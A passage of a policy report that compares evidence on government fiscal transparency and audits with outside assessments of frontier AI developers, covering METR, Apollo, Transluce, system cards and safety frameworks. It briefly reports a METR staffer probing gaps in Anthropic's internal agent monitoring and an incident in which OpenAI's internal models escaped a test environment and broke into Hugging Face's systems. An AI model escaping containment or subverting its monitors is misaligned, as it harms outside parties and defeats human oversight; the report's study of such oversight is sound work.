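Later research on the IMF's data standards reached similar conclusions. A second paper called *Does transparency pay?* (Choi and Hashimoto, 2018) used daily bond prices and found that investors responded well to news that a country had signed up. *Improving Sovereign Financing Conditions Through Data Transparency* (2022), an IMF working paper, also linked joining to better borrowing terms. Both studies track bonds around the time a country joins.

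However, more disclosure does not always go with cheaper borrowing. De Renzio and Wehner describe a 2014 study by Wang and colleagues of 562 bond issues by American states between 1986 and 2012. States with moderate transparency paid the least to borrow, while those with low or high transparency paid more. This is another correlation. Lenders may dislike what the most open states reveal, or states in financial trouble may be pressed to disclose more. Glennerster and Shin's finding that the gains shrink as countries become more transparent fits the fall in costs between low and moderate transparency, but it does not explain why costs would then rise.

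### School grants in Uganda

The best-known evidence that publishing budget information changes what governments do comes from Ugandan primary schools. The central government gave each school a grant for textbooks, maintenance and other non-wage costs. In 1995 the grant was 2,500 shillings a year for each younger pupil and 4,000 for each older one. The money passed through district officials first.

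The ministry released the programme's money regularly, and a World Bank analysis of the official figures suggested that richer and poorer people benefited about equally. But those figures recorded only what the ministry had sent. To find out how much reached schools, the World Bank and the Ugandan government surveyed 250 schools in 18 districts in 1996. Reinikka and Svensson (2005), in *Fighting Corruption to Improve Schooling*, report that the average school had received only 24% of its grant in 1995 (25% in a later version of their work). More than half the schools had received nothing. Local officials and politicians had taken most of the money, and schools in poor communities had lost the most.

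The government responded by publishing the monthly transfers to each district in national newspapers and their local-language editions. Schools also posted the figures on notice boards. Parents and head teachers could see what the ministry had sent and ask the district about any money that hadn't arrived. When researchers surveyed schools again in 2002, they found that the average school had received 82% of its grant in 2001, but about 30% of schools were still getting less than two-thirds of theirs.

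The rise after the newspaper campaign may have had other causes, so Reinikka and Svensson looked for schools that the campaign had reached less well, using distance from the nearest newspaper outlet as a proxy. They tested head teachers on the rules of the grant and the dates when the ministry released the money, and found that those who worked closer to an outlet knew more. They then examined whether schools with better-informed heads had gained more money.

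Directly comparing schools with better- and worse-informed heads would be misleading, because a capable head teacher may be good both at following the news and at getting money out of officials. Reinikka and Svensson therefore used only the part of each head's knowledge that distance could predict. They also compared each school with itself in 1995, which removed the effect of any fixed advantage. If a school's head was one standard deviation better informed, a fairly large difference, its share of the grant rose by an extra 44 percentage points.

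The argument holds only if information was the only way that distance from a newspaper outlet affected the money schools received. Schools near an outlet might also be nearer to towns, district offices or wealthier parents. Reinikka and Svensson adjusted for income and also checked enrolment. From 1991 to 1995, before the campaign, a school's distance from an outlet was unrelated to how fast its enrolment grew. Afterwards, enrolment grew faster at schools near an outlet. The researchers concluded that the recovered money had brought in more pupils. They also cited work by Martina Björkman, who found that pupils scored better in the leaving exam in districts where more newspapers circulated.

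Critics have mostly objected that other changes at the time make the campaign's effect hard to isolate. In 1997, the year the campaign began, the government also stopped primary schools from charging fees, and the average school nearly doubled in size between the two surveys. Hubbard (2007), in *Putting the Power of Transparency in Context*, accepts that information played a critical role but argues that other policies and reforms help to explain the fall in corruption. Hubbard also found that the real value of the stolen money fell by only 12% over six years, and that the campaign seemed to become less effective over time.

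The share of the grants reaching schools could have risen from 24% to 82% while the amount officials took fell by only 12%, if the budget grew enough. Suppose officials took 76 shillings from a budget of 100, and later took 18% of a budget of 370. The amount they took would have fallen only to about 67 shillings. This would have been a success for schools, which would have received far more money because the whole increase in the budget would have reached them. But most of the people who had been living off the grants could have gone on doing so.

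De Renzio and Wehner largely side with the critics. They think communities with easy access to newspapers probably differ from others in ways the data do not capture, and that nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from publication. They also cite Geir Sundet, who reported in 2008 that attempts to replicate the Ugandan success had been less successful. Kenya and Tanzania ran similar newspaper campaigns, and many countries still use surveys that track spending. Yet Haus and colleagues were surprised to find no further work of this kind in peer-reviewed journals.

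Kuecken and Valfort (2015), in *Fighting corruption does improve schooling*, put the original data through a fresh analysis. They were worried that the abolition of fees, rather than the campaign, might be behind the results, and they added tests for this. Their verdict differs by outcome:

- Theft of the grants: they confirmed that the campaign reduced it.
- Enrolment: they found an increase, but only with a more accurate measure that Reinikka and Svensson introduced in 2011.
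- Learning: they could not support the claim that pupils learned more.

Kuecken and Valfort accepted results at a significance level of 15%, where economists usually want 10% or less, so the lack of a significant effect on learning is fairly informative. The journal version of their paper has a more cautious title, *Information Reduces Corruption and Improves Enrolment (But Not Schooling)*.

The campaign probably did make officials steal a smaller share of the money, although it may not have caused the whole rise. It had unusual advantages. The figures were simple, they concerned money that a reader's own district had received, and parents had a role in running schools. Most importantly, the ministry published what it had sent, so the embarrassment fell on district officials rather than on the ministry. A government that reports its own deficit has much less reason to be candid, and so does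 a company that reports on its own models.

### Which effects are well supported

The evidence of an effect is strongest for corruption, but mainly where a government sends in auditors. The evidence that publication alone reduces corruption depends heavily on findings from Uganda. Cross-country comparisons link transparency to less corruption, though one study in the 2017 review found this only where a free press could spread the information and voters could act on it in elections.

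A study of public contracts by Bauhr and colleagues, described by Haus and colleagues, offers some further support. It covered more than 3.5 million contracts in 30 European countries between 2006 and 2015. A single bidder in a market that should have several is a warning sign of corruption, and this was less common when public bodies published more about a contract, especially in the call for bids. Rival firms had a reason to read the notices and could respond by bidding. The study does not prove cause and effect, but it fits the Ugandan case, where the people who saw the figures also stood to gain from using them.

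There is also reasonable evidence that transparency lowers governments' borrowing costs, at least in countries that start out with little transparency and open up to investors. Transparency is correlated with steadier budgets around elections in more than one set of countries, and a causal link is plausible but has not been established. The evidence on deficits and debt is more mixed. One study of up to 41 countries found that more transparent governments had smaller deficits but no less debt.

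The evidence is thinnest on whether people end up better off. Uganda's schools probably got more money and more pupils, but there is no good evidence that the pupils learned more. Transparency may improve public services only in some circumstances. Haus and colleagues cite a study of 414 communes in Vietnam which suggests this is more likely where local officials have a lot of discretion over who gets what.

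Advocates still tend to claim more than this. *The future of fiscal transparency* (Martínez Oriol and Ferreira, 2025) says that studies have "demonstrated" benefits such as higher tax collection and lower borrowing costs. Haus and colleagues had classed two of the studies it cites, one on taxes in Brazil and one on borrowing by emerging economies, as unable to establish causation.

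## What do independent audits add to self-reporting?

In an external audit, someone independent of an organization checks its records and conduct. Experiments in Indonesia and Brazil show that officials steal less when they expect an audit. The evidence for publication alone is weaker. Fear of prosecution seems to deter officials more than fear of bad publicity. Frontier AI developers have recently allowed outside assessments, but they choose the assessors and control much of what the assessors can publish.

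### Road building in Indonesia

The best-known experiment studied roads that Indonesian villages were building with public money. Government auditors normally checked about 4% of these projects. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, arranged for a randomly chosen group of villages to be told in advance that auditors would definitely come, so the other villages show what would have happened without the warning. The sample was 608 villages in East and Central Java, according to *Combating Corruption in Community Development in Indonesia*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials.

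Olken could not rely on the villages' own accounts to measure theft, so engineers independently estimated how much material and labour had gone into each road and what it should have cost. Olken compared their estimates with the villages' official spending reports and counted the difference as missing money. A village that claimed more gravel than it had laid would show a gap even if its paperwork was in order.

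Making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points. This more than justified the cost of the audits, although a lot of money still went missing.

Olken also tried to involve more villagers in monitoring the projects, but this had little effect on average. According to the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, it reduced missing wages but not missing materials. A likely reason is that labourers notice when they are underpaid, whereas nobody in particular loses out when a road contains too little gravel.

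Haus and colleagues report that Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) later reanalysed the data and, unlike Olken, found that community monitoring reduced missing funds, but only in villages that had not been promised an audit. Olken had assigned the audits and the community monitoring separately, so some villages had both, some had one and some had neither. Villagers who knew that auditors were coming took less part in monitoring. On its own, community monitoring may have worked as well as the audits and been almost three times as cost-effective.

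The reanalysis does not overturn the finding that audits work, but it suggests that an official check can displace scrutiny by other people, so adding one may achieve less than it appears to.

### Why the chance of a check matters

Economists explain results like Olken's by comparing what an official gains from stealing with what the theft is likely to cost:

**Expected cost = chance of a check × chance that the check detects the theft × penalty**

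Suppose an official could steal $10,000, an audit would have a 50% chance of detecting the theft, and the penalty would be equivalent to losing $50,000. If the chance of an audit is 4%, the expected cost of stealing is 0.04 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $1,000, so the official gains by stealing. If an audit is certain, the expected cost rises to $25,000, and the official would lose by stealing. But if the penalty is only $10,000, the expected cost is $5,000 even when an audit is certain, so the official still gains by stealing.

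Audits deter wrongdoing only if there is some chance that they will happen, detect it and lead to a penalty. The penalty could be a fine, prison, a lost election or a ruined career. Because deterrence depends on the official's own estimate of these odds, announcing an audit can change behaviour before any auditor arrives.

An experiment in Brazil suggests that audits can reduce corruption even when they are not certain to happen. Zamboni and Litschig (2018) studied municipalities randomly assigned a 20-percentage-point increase in their annual chance of a federal audit, about a fifth of the increase in Indonesia. Haus and colleagues report that the share of purchasing processes with evidence of corruption fell by about 15 percentage points, and the share of the money by about 10. These figures measure suspicious contracts rather than missing money, so they do not show that the Brazilian audits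 worked better than Olken's.

The higher risk of an audit did not make people more satisfied with health services or improve compliance with the rules of a cash transfer programme. Zamboni and Litschig attribute the difference to how likely and how severe the sanctions were. That fits the formula, since raising the chance of a check achieves little if the penalty is weak. But satisfaction with a clinic also depends on many things besides officials' honesty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

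### Publicity or prosecution

Most of these studies cannot fully separate the effect of officials' fear of voters from the effect of their fear of prosecutors. Research on the Brazilian programme comes closest, because it has examined the programme's effects on elections as well as on corruption.

From 2003 the federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited how they had spent federal money and published the results, some before the 2004 local elections and others after. Ferraz and Finan (2008) used this timing to compare mayors with similar levels of reported corruption, so that the main difference was whether voters had seen the findings. When auditors had found two violations, publication before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by about seven percentage points. The effect was stronger in places with a local radio station to spread the news.

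This design isolates the effect of publicity on votes, because auditors visited both groups of municipalities and prosecutors could pursue mayors in either. It shows that disclosure can penalize the discloser, which is one of the five links between publication and changed conduct. It does not show that the prospect of losing votes makes mayors more honest.

Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had already been audited with others that had not. Corruption was about 8% lower in those with an earlier audit, and legal action was about 20% more likely. Haus and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the audits worked mainly by raising the chances of a police crackdown or a conviction in court. Avis and colleagues used a model of how mayors weigh these legal risks against the fear of losing an election to separate the two effects. No experiment has removed one threat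 and left the other, so exactly how much each contributed is uncertain.

### Choosing the auditor and timing the report

An Italian reform shows why it matters who picks the auditor. Mayors used to appoint the auditors who checked their municipalities' accounts, until the government began assigning auditors at random. Each municipality switched when its auditor's three-year term ran out, so Vannutelli (2021) could compare municipalities that had switched with those that had not yet switched.

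After the reform changed how municipalities got their auditors, their average net surplus rose by about 1% of the annual budget, according to Haus and colleagues. Municipalities already had auditors before the reform, so that change probably explains the improvement. A larger surplus is evidence of tighter budgeting, but not necessarily of less theft.

The effect of an audit on voters also depends on its timing. Berliner and Wehner (2021) studied South African by-elections held after local councillors had died, because the deaths were unlikely to be related to when audit reports came out. The mayor's party gained about five percentage points when a national report showed that the municipality's audit had improved, and lost about as much when the result was poor. Both effects appeared only if the by-election came soon after the report.

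Larreguy and colleagues (2020) found that the electoral effect of audits in Mexico depended on local media. Where a pre-election audit had found substantial unauthorised or badly targeted spending, each additional local broadcaster reduced the vote for the mayor's party by about one percentage point. Where the audit was favourable, an additional broadcaster helped the party. In South Africa the effect did not depend on local media, perhaps because the national report attracted enough attention by itself.

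Officials can exploit a predictable audit schedule. Mayors in Puerto Rico knew when auditors would come and reduced corruption only temporarily. Auditors also need records that the people being audited have not prepared for the audit. None of these studies tested different levels of auditor access, but Olken's engineers found the missing money because they did not rely on the villages' own figures.

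Governments' experience therefore suggests four questions about any audit: who appoints the auditor, what the auditor can examine, whether the findings come out in time to be useful, and whether anyone can punish any misconduct they reveal.

### Outside assessors at AI developers

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that, until recently, outside evaluators mostly tested frontier models through an external interface. Such tests can show a model's capabilities, but they reveal much less about how a company supervises the models its own staff use, or whether it follows its safety framework. To assess these, evaluators need to see the company's internal systems and talk to its staff.

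METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, ran the first such "embedded" assessment in March 2026. One staff member spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities unknown to the company. In July and August, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The investigators could not query the model involved, and they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

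In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work. OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors. These arrangements are voluntary, unlike the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028.

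| | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors | Illinois audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Voluntary | Voluntary pilots | Legal duty from 2028 |
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI | The developer |
| Access | Similar to Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Selected models, records and staff; varies by assessor | Unredacted documents, under conditions the developer may set |
| Redaction | Anthropic, within agreed categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information | The developer publishes a redacted report |
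| Assessor's power to punish | None | None | None, but the attorney general can seek a fine |

METR has been wary of the word "audit". In an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that it had never meant to claim to have audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

### Who chooses and pays the assessors

In all three arrangements the company chooses who examines it, as Italian mayors did before the reform. An assessor who wants to be chosen again has a reason not to upset the company. The Illinois rules on conflicts of interest limit the problem, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year. The state could prevent this by assigning auditors itself, perhaps at random, much as the European Commission can appoint its own experts.

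Anthropic lists independence among its criteria for evaluators, who should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR falls well short of the standard for financial auditors. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models for research, which Gyges considers a valuable payment in kind. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges also objects that METR has only about 35 employees and that Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time.

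These ties do not show that METR has softened its findings, and it has published at least one judgement less favourable than Anthropic's own. However, rules for auditors usually restrict close ties without requiring proof of bias, because outsiders can rarely find it. Gyges's point about Anthropic's power to end the arrangement does not depend on anyone's motives.

OpenAI isn't paying Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, for its six-week pilot, but it covers the computing costs. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI must approve each member of the team and can screen them for security risks and conflicts of interest. Screening is reasonable when the team will see sensitive systems, but it also gives the company some control over who examines it.

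Goodfire will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, so its role is less like an auditor's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Mowshowitz also relays a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

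Governments could reduce this dependence by paying for assessors or guaranteeing their access. Anthropic aims to publish a proposal on both, and on evaluators' independence, by December 15, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

### What assessors can examine

METR's work at Anthropic shows what a well-informed outsider can add to a company's own account. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, which said that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. One of Anthropic's indicators implied 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than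 "less than two".

The public statement was not false, and it would be hard to show that it broke a law against misleading claims. Only someone who had seen the private report could tell how close the company was to the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

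METR worked on these questions from August 12 to October 29, starting before Anthropic announced the employee-like access. Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics and test scores for unreleased models, and let it interview researchers. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Even so, Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations. The six METR employees who now work at Anthropic can use internal tools on similar terms to the company's risk assessment staff.

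OpenAI is offering less than the "employee level" access that its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised. Researchers told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that the programme fell far short of this, and Transluce agrees that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with some of the company's tests and many records of past runs. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused, which should help readers judge how far to trust its conclusions.

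Access is of limited use without something definite to check. Olken's engineers could compare a road with a bill for gravel. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not usually make structured, standard claims about safety that an outsider could verify or disprove. There is also no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran the tests it described, but nobody knows whether passing them means the model is safe.

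A six-person team from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will spend four months at OpenAI testing four specific claims that it can try to disprove. One is that models have not tried to subvert their developers during internal use. Another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any such attempt. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) nevertheless warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

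The Illinois auditor will have an easier question to answer, because the standard is the developer's own framework. If the developer has committed to a test before every release, the auditor can check whether it ran the test. But a vague framework would give the auditor little to check.

### What the public gets to read

Giving an assessor good access does not guarantee that anyone else gets good information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or three times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot see it.

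Anthropic said it made the redactions to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The concern is plausible, since an assessment of how quickly a company is improving its models will draw on the information its competitors want. But METR said the redactions left outsiders relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

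METR has some protection against abusive redactions. In this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The employee-like arrangement announced in October limits Anthropic more. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings and can remove only material in agreed categories, although EconoTimes notes that Anthropic decides what falls into them. For an earlier report on the Claude Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) read the unredacted original and assessed the redactions, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons justified them. Readers who can't see the evidence can then at least learn whether an outsider thinks the redactions are reasonable.

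Redaction does not always undermine an audit. METR also ran a pilot in early 2026 in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it marked in the text.

OpenAI's restrictions are tighter in one respect, because Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about. Transluce will, however, give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo faces a different limit, which Mowshowitz quotes. It cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm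 something, Apollo can report the refusal. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

The South African by-elections show that a finding can come out too late to matter. METR's review of models that existed on July 15 appeared on November 5, after Anthropic had been able to use them for nearly four months. For AI developers, the equivalent of an election is a decision to release a model or give it more responsibility inside the company. An annual Illinois audit could easily arrive after several such decisions.

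Companies also want time to fix problems before findings are published. OpenAI included this in the principles for outside assessors it published in September, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Delay makes sense when a finding describes a security weakness that others could exploit, but less sense when the finding is that a company has broken its own rules. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every quarter, with only a narrow right to redact. Continuous assessment would also make it harder for a company to behave well only when it expects to be assessed.

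### Who can act on a bad finding

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. METR's staff have similar access but less authority, because bank examiners work for the government, which can impose penalties. If METR finds something alarming, it can tell Anthropic and publish what the company does not redact.

Transluce has a slightly clearer route for disputes. It can take a disagreement over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's safety committee. Charnock and colleagues suggest that every developer make a senior employee responsible for responding to assessors, and say publicly which recommendations it intends to adopt. Under their proposal, serious problems would go to the board, and to a government body if that failed. A public reply would give the assessors something close to Bovens's forum, since the company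 would have to explain itself. The threat of consequences would still depend on the board, or on an official who chose to pursue the matter.

Fear of prosecution accounted for most of the audits' effect in Brazil, so voluntary assessments will probably deter AI companies less than the audit studies might suggest. A skilled outsider can still help a company that wants to find its own mistakes, as METR did when it found gaps in Anthropic's monitoring. Breaking a published framework is a violation in all three states, so an assessor's report could also allow an attorney general to act on a breach they would never have discovered themselves.

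Illinois comes closest to the full formula. Once the duty takes effect, an annual check is almost certain. The chance of detection depends on how good the auditor is and how specific the framework is. The penalty is the weak part, because the maximum fine is small for a company of this size and the state receives only a redacted report.

### Employees who report problems

Auditors come at intervals and look where they suspect a problem, while employees are there all the time and may know exactly where to look. Protecting employees who report problems therefore raises the chance of detection. It may also deter misconduct, because managers can't be sure who will report it.

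California's protection against retaliation covers only staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who came across a falsified test result would have to rely on more general employment law. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill reduced the number of people it protected and weakened safeguards that critics had sought.

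Problems that whistleblowers report through a company's anonymous channel may also never become known outside the company. Reporting to the attorney general, who can investigate and bring a case, is therefore the most valuable route that the California and Illinois laws protect.

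## How much do the published documents tell a reader?

An auditor or attorney general can catch a developer breaking its promises only if those promises are clear enough to check. Researchers have scored governments' budget documents for two decades, and the average country still publishes much less than an informed debate needs. AI developers' documents have grown from a page or two in 2019 to more than a hundred pages, but they still reveal little about training data and computing power, and outsiders cannot check many of their most important claims.

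### How to judge a document

The IMF's 2014 code turns the qualities of good fiscal reporting, such as reliability and timeliness, into specific practices and sets basic, good and advanced standards for each. For example, publishing final annual accounts within 12 months of the end of the year is basic, within nine months is good, and within six is advanced. The code also covers whether an independent auditor examines the accounts and whether the government explains large revisions to past figures.

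A government can meet several of these standards without informing anyone. In *Varieties of Transparency* (2006), David Heald, a British scholar of public-sector accounting, distinguished nominal transparency, where information is public, from effective transparency, where people can understand and use it. He warned of a "transparency illusion", in which a government appears more open on some index but readers learn no more than before.

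How well transparency works depends partly on readers' skills and time, but also on how easy the documents are to use. A budget that lists this year's spending on hospitals is of limited use if it omits last year's figure, or if the ministry moved some hospital spending under another heading.

### What governments publish

The International Budget Partnership, which campaigns for open budgets, has compared countries through its Open Budget Survey since 2006. A researcher in each country, usually from a civil society group, answers 218 questions, and in most countries a government official reviews the draft. The Institute of National Affairs' *Open Budget Survey (OBS) 2025 Papua New Guinea* (2026) states that 145 of the answers count towards scores. Of these, 109 concern eight budget documents and produce a transparency score from 0 to 100. Another 18 cover the public's chances to take part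 in budgeting, and 18 cover oversight by the legislature and the national auditor.

A transparency score of 61 means a country probably publishes enough to support informed public debate. A document counts as public only if it is online by a set deadline. The table shows the deadlines and the survey's scores for the contents of two countries' documents, taken from the International Budget Partnership's *Open Budget Survey 2025* for Ukraine and its *Tajikistan*.

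| Document | Deadline | Ukraine | Tajikistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Budget Statement | One month before the budget proposal | 83 | 56 |
| Executive's Budget Proposal | Before the legislature approves it | 68 | 54 |
| Enacted Budget | Three months after approval | 95 | 83 |
| Citizens Budget, a simplified version | Same as the document it simplifies | 50 | 50 |
| In-Year Reports | Three months after the period they cover | 96 | 59 |
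| Mid-Year Review | Three months after the middle of the year | Not produced | 48 |
| Year-End Report | 12 months after the end of the year | 57 | Not produced |
| Audit Report | 18 months after the end of the year | 62 | 38 |
| **Overall transparency score** | | **65** | **47** |

Both countries described the approved budget well but did worse on the documents that compare plans with results. Among wealthier countries, OECD members publish their year-end accounts, but many publish no pre-budget statement or mid-year report. A government should use the mid-year report, which Ukraine also lacks, to explain why its plans have changed.

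Rwanda publishes all eight documents but still tells readers too little, and it scored only 55. According to Transparency International Rwanda's *Policy Brief on Open Budget Survey (OBS) 2025* (2026), the mid-year document revised the figures for spending, revenue and debt without adequate explanation. The audited accounts for 2022/23 came out about 17 months after the year ended, too late to inform many of the decisions that followed. The budget proposal gave detailed projections but few past results, which made it hard for members of parliament to compare what a ministry wanted with what it had previously spent.

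Across all the countries in the 2025 edition, the average score was 45 for transparency and only 17 for public participation. The subtitle of the International Budget Partnership's global report, *Twenty Years of Open Budgets*, says that accountability has not kept pace with transparency. Papua New Guinea, for example, scored 46 for transparency, 30 for oversight and 2 for participation. Oversight can also be uneven within a country. Rwanda's auditor scored 89 and its parliament 47, so the auditor may find problems that parliament does not pursue.

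International Budget Partnership's *Towards Closing the Debt Accountability Gap*, a pilot study of public debt in 11 countries, found a similar weakness. In five of them, the legislature reviewed the government's debt strategy while planning the budget. Only one legislature reviewed a debt report afterwards, although most had the authority to do so. Indonesia's national auditor was the only one to audit public debt and publish the results every year.

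Countries that join the Open Government Partnership commit to reforms in action plans. The partnership's *Opening Public Budgets* reports that 58% of members reach the 61 mark, against 15% of other countries. But fiscal transparency is one of the entry criteria, as the Institute of National Affairs points out, so members were probably more open before they joined. The share of members reaching the mark has risen from 31% in 2012, which is better evidence that joining helps, although the membership may also have changed since then.

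The survey measures whether information is available, timely and comprehensive. It does not test whether the figures are true, so a government could score well with a budget that hides a large debt.

### From model cards to system cards

The model card began as a short document for people deciding whether to use a model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2019) proposed one or two pages, with test results broken down by group. Its example card, for a system that detects smiles in photographs, gave separate error rates for men and women and for younger and older people. A buyer could then see whether a model with good average results worked badly for some of the people it would be used on.

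Developers adopted model cards widely but filled them in unevenly. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) studied 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers completed the training section most consistently. They most often left out the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation, even though model cards were meant in large part to report the last two.

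The largest developers later published much longer system cards. OpenAI released one with GPT-4 in 2023, along with a technical report in which it declined to disclose the model's size, training data and computing power, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 was 120 pages long. Such cards contain far more information than the 2019 format about dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, but often less about how the developer built the model.

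A 2019 model card helped a buyer choose a model for a task, whereas much of a modern system card explains why the developer thinks the model is safe enough to release. The developer also judges whether that evidence is good enough, and it has usually decided to release the model by the time anyone outside reads the card.

Some cards have also come out late. Google took so long to publish a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. Meta published no technical report at all for Llama 4. The state laws should reduce this problem because they now require covered developers to publish a transparency report by the time a model is released.

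The laws require less disclosure about what happens after a model is released. A safety framework resembles a budget proposal, since it sets out what the developer plans to do. A system card describes the model at release. Neither California nor New York requires developers to publish the equivalent of a year-end report, comparing their promises and predictions with what happened once people were using the model. Incident reports cover some of this, but they are confidential. Illinois will require a public summary of each audit from 2028. Anthropic's risk reports, such as the one METR reviewed in 2026, come closer to a year-end report because they assess models the company is already using.

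### How developers score

AI's closest equivalent to the Open Budget Survey is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities. It scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models, including training data, computing power, risks, usage policies and effects on society. For the first edition, in 2023, the researchers searched public sources for 100 pieces of information about each company and gave a point for each one they found.

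| Edition | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40 |

The index itself caused part of the rise in 2024. The researchers asked companies to submit their own reports that year, and many disclosed information they had not made public before. This suggests that companies will reveal more when someone asks specific questions and publishes a ranking, even without a law.

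The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half. If the newcomers averaged 20 points, the other nine would have averaged about 49, and the newcomers would account for roughly half of the 18-point fall. The new indicators could explain some of the rest. But some companies clearly became less open. Meta, which published no technical report for its new model, fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18.

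The differences between companies are more informative than the average. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and it also gave auditors and others access to the data. Its example shows that a large company can disclose far more than most do and stay in business. It does not prove that a frontier developer could do the same without any disadvantage, because IBM's models are much smaller than those the state laws cover. Stanford HAI concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's own priorities rather than on incentives across the industry.

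The whole industry disclosed little about training data, computing power, how people use the models, and the effects on society. Ten of the 13 companies gave none of the key information about environmental impact. The state laws will change this only slightly, since the documents they require developers to publish mainly concern catastrophic risk. A developer could comply fully with SB 53 and still get a low score.

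Like the Open Budget Survey, the index gives credit for disclosure without testing whether it is accurate. It also combines many kinds of information into one score. A reader concerned about biological weapons would learn little from a company's overall score, and would learn more from what the company disclosed about that risk.

### Safety frameworks

Outside reviewers have given companies' safety frameworks low marks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best part of every framework would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks stated in numbers how much risk the company would accept, or named a capability level at which it would pause development.

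The Future of Life Institute graded eight companies more broadly in the December 2025 edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest overall grade, a C+. No company got higher than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing human extinction or a permanent loss of control. Both sets of grades date from before SB 53 took effect, when publishing the frameworks was voluntary, and companies may have improved them since.

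The reviewers want stricter safety practices, and companies can reasonably object to some of the criteria. An aircraft manufacturer can estimate the chance of engine failure from millions of flights, but nobody has comparable data on AI models helping to cause a catastrophe. A precise figure for acceptable risk could therefore give a false impression of certainty. Some of the low marks reflect how little anyone knows about measuring these risks.

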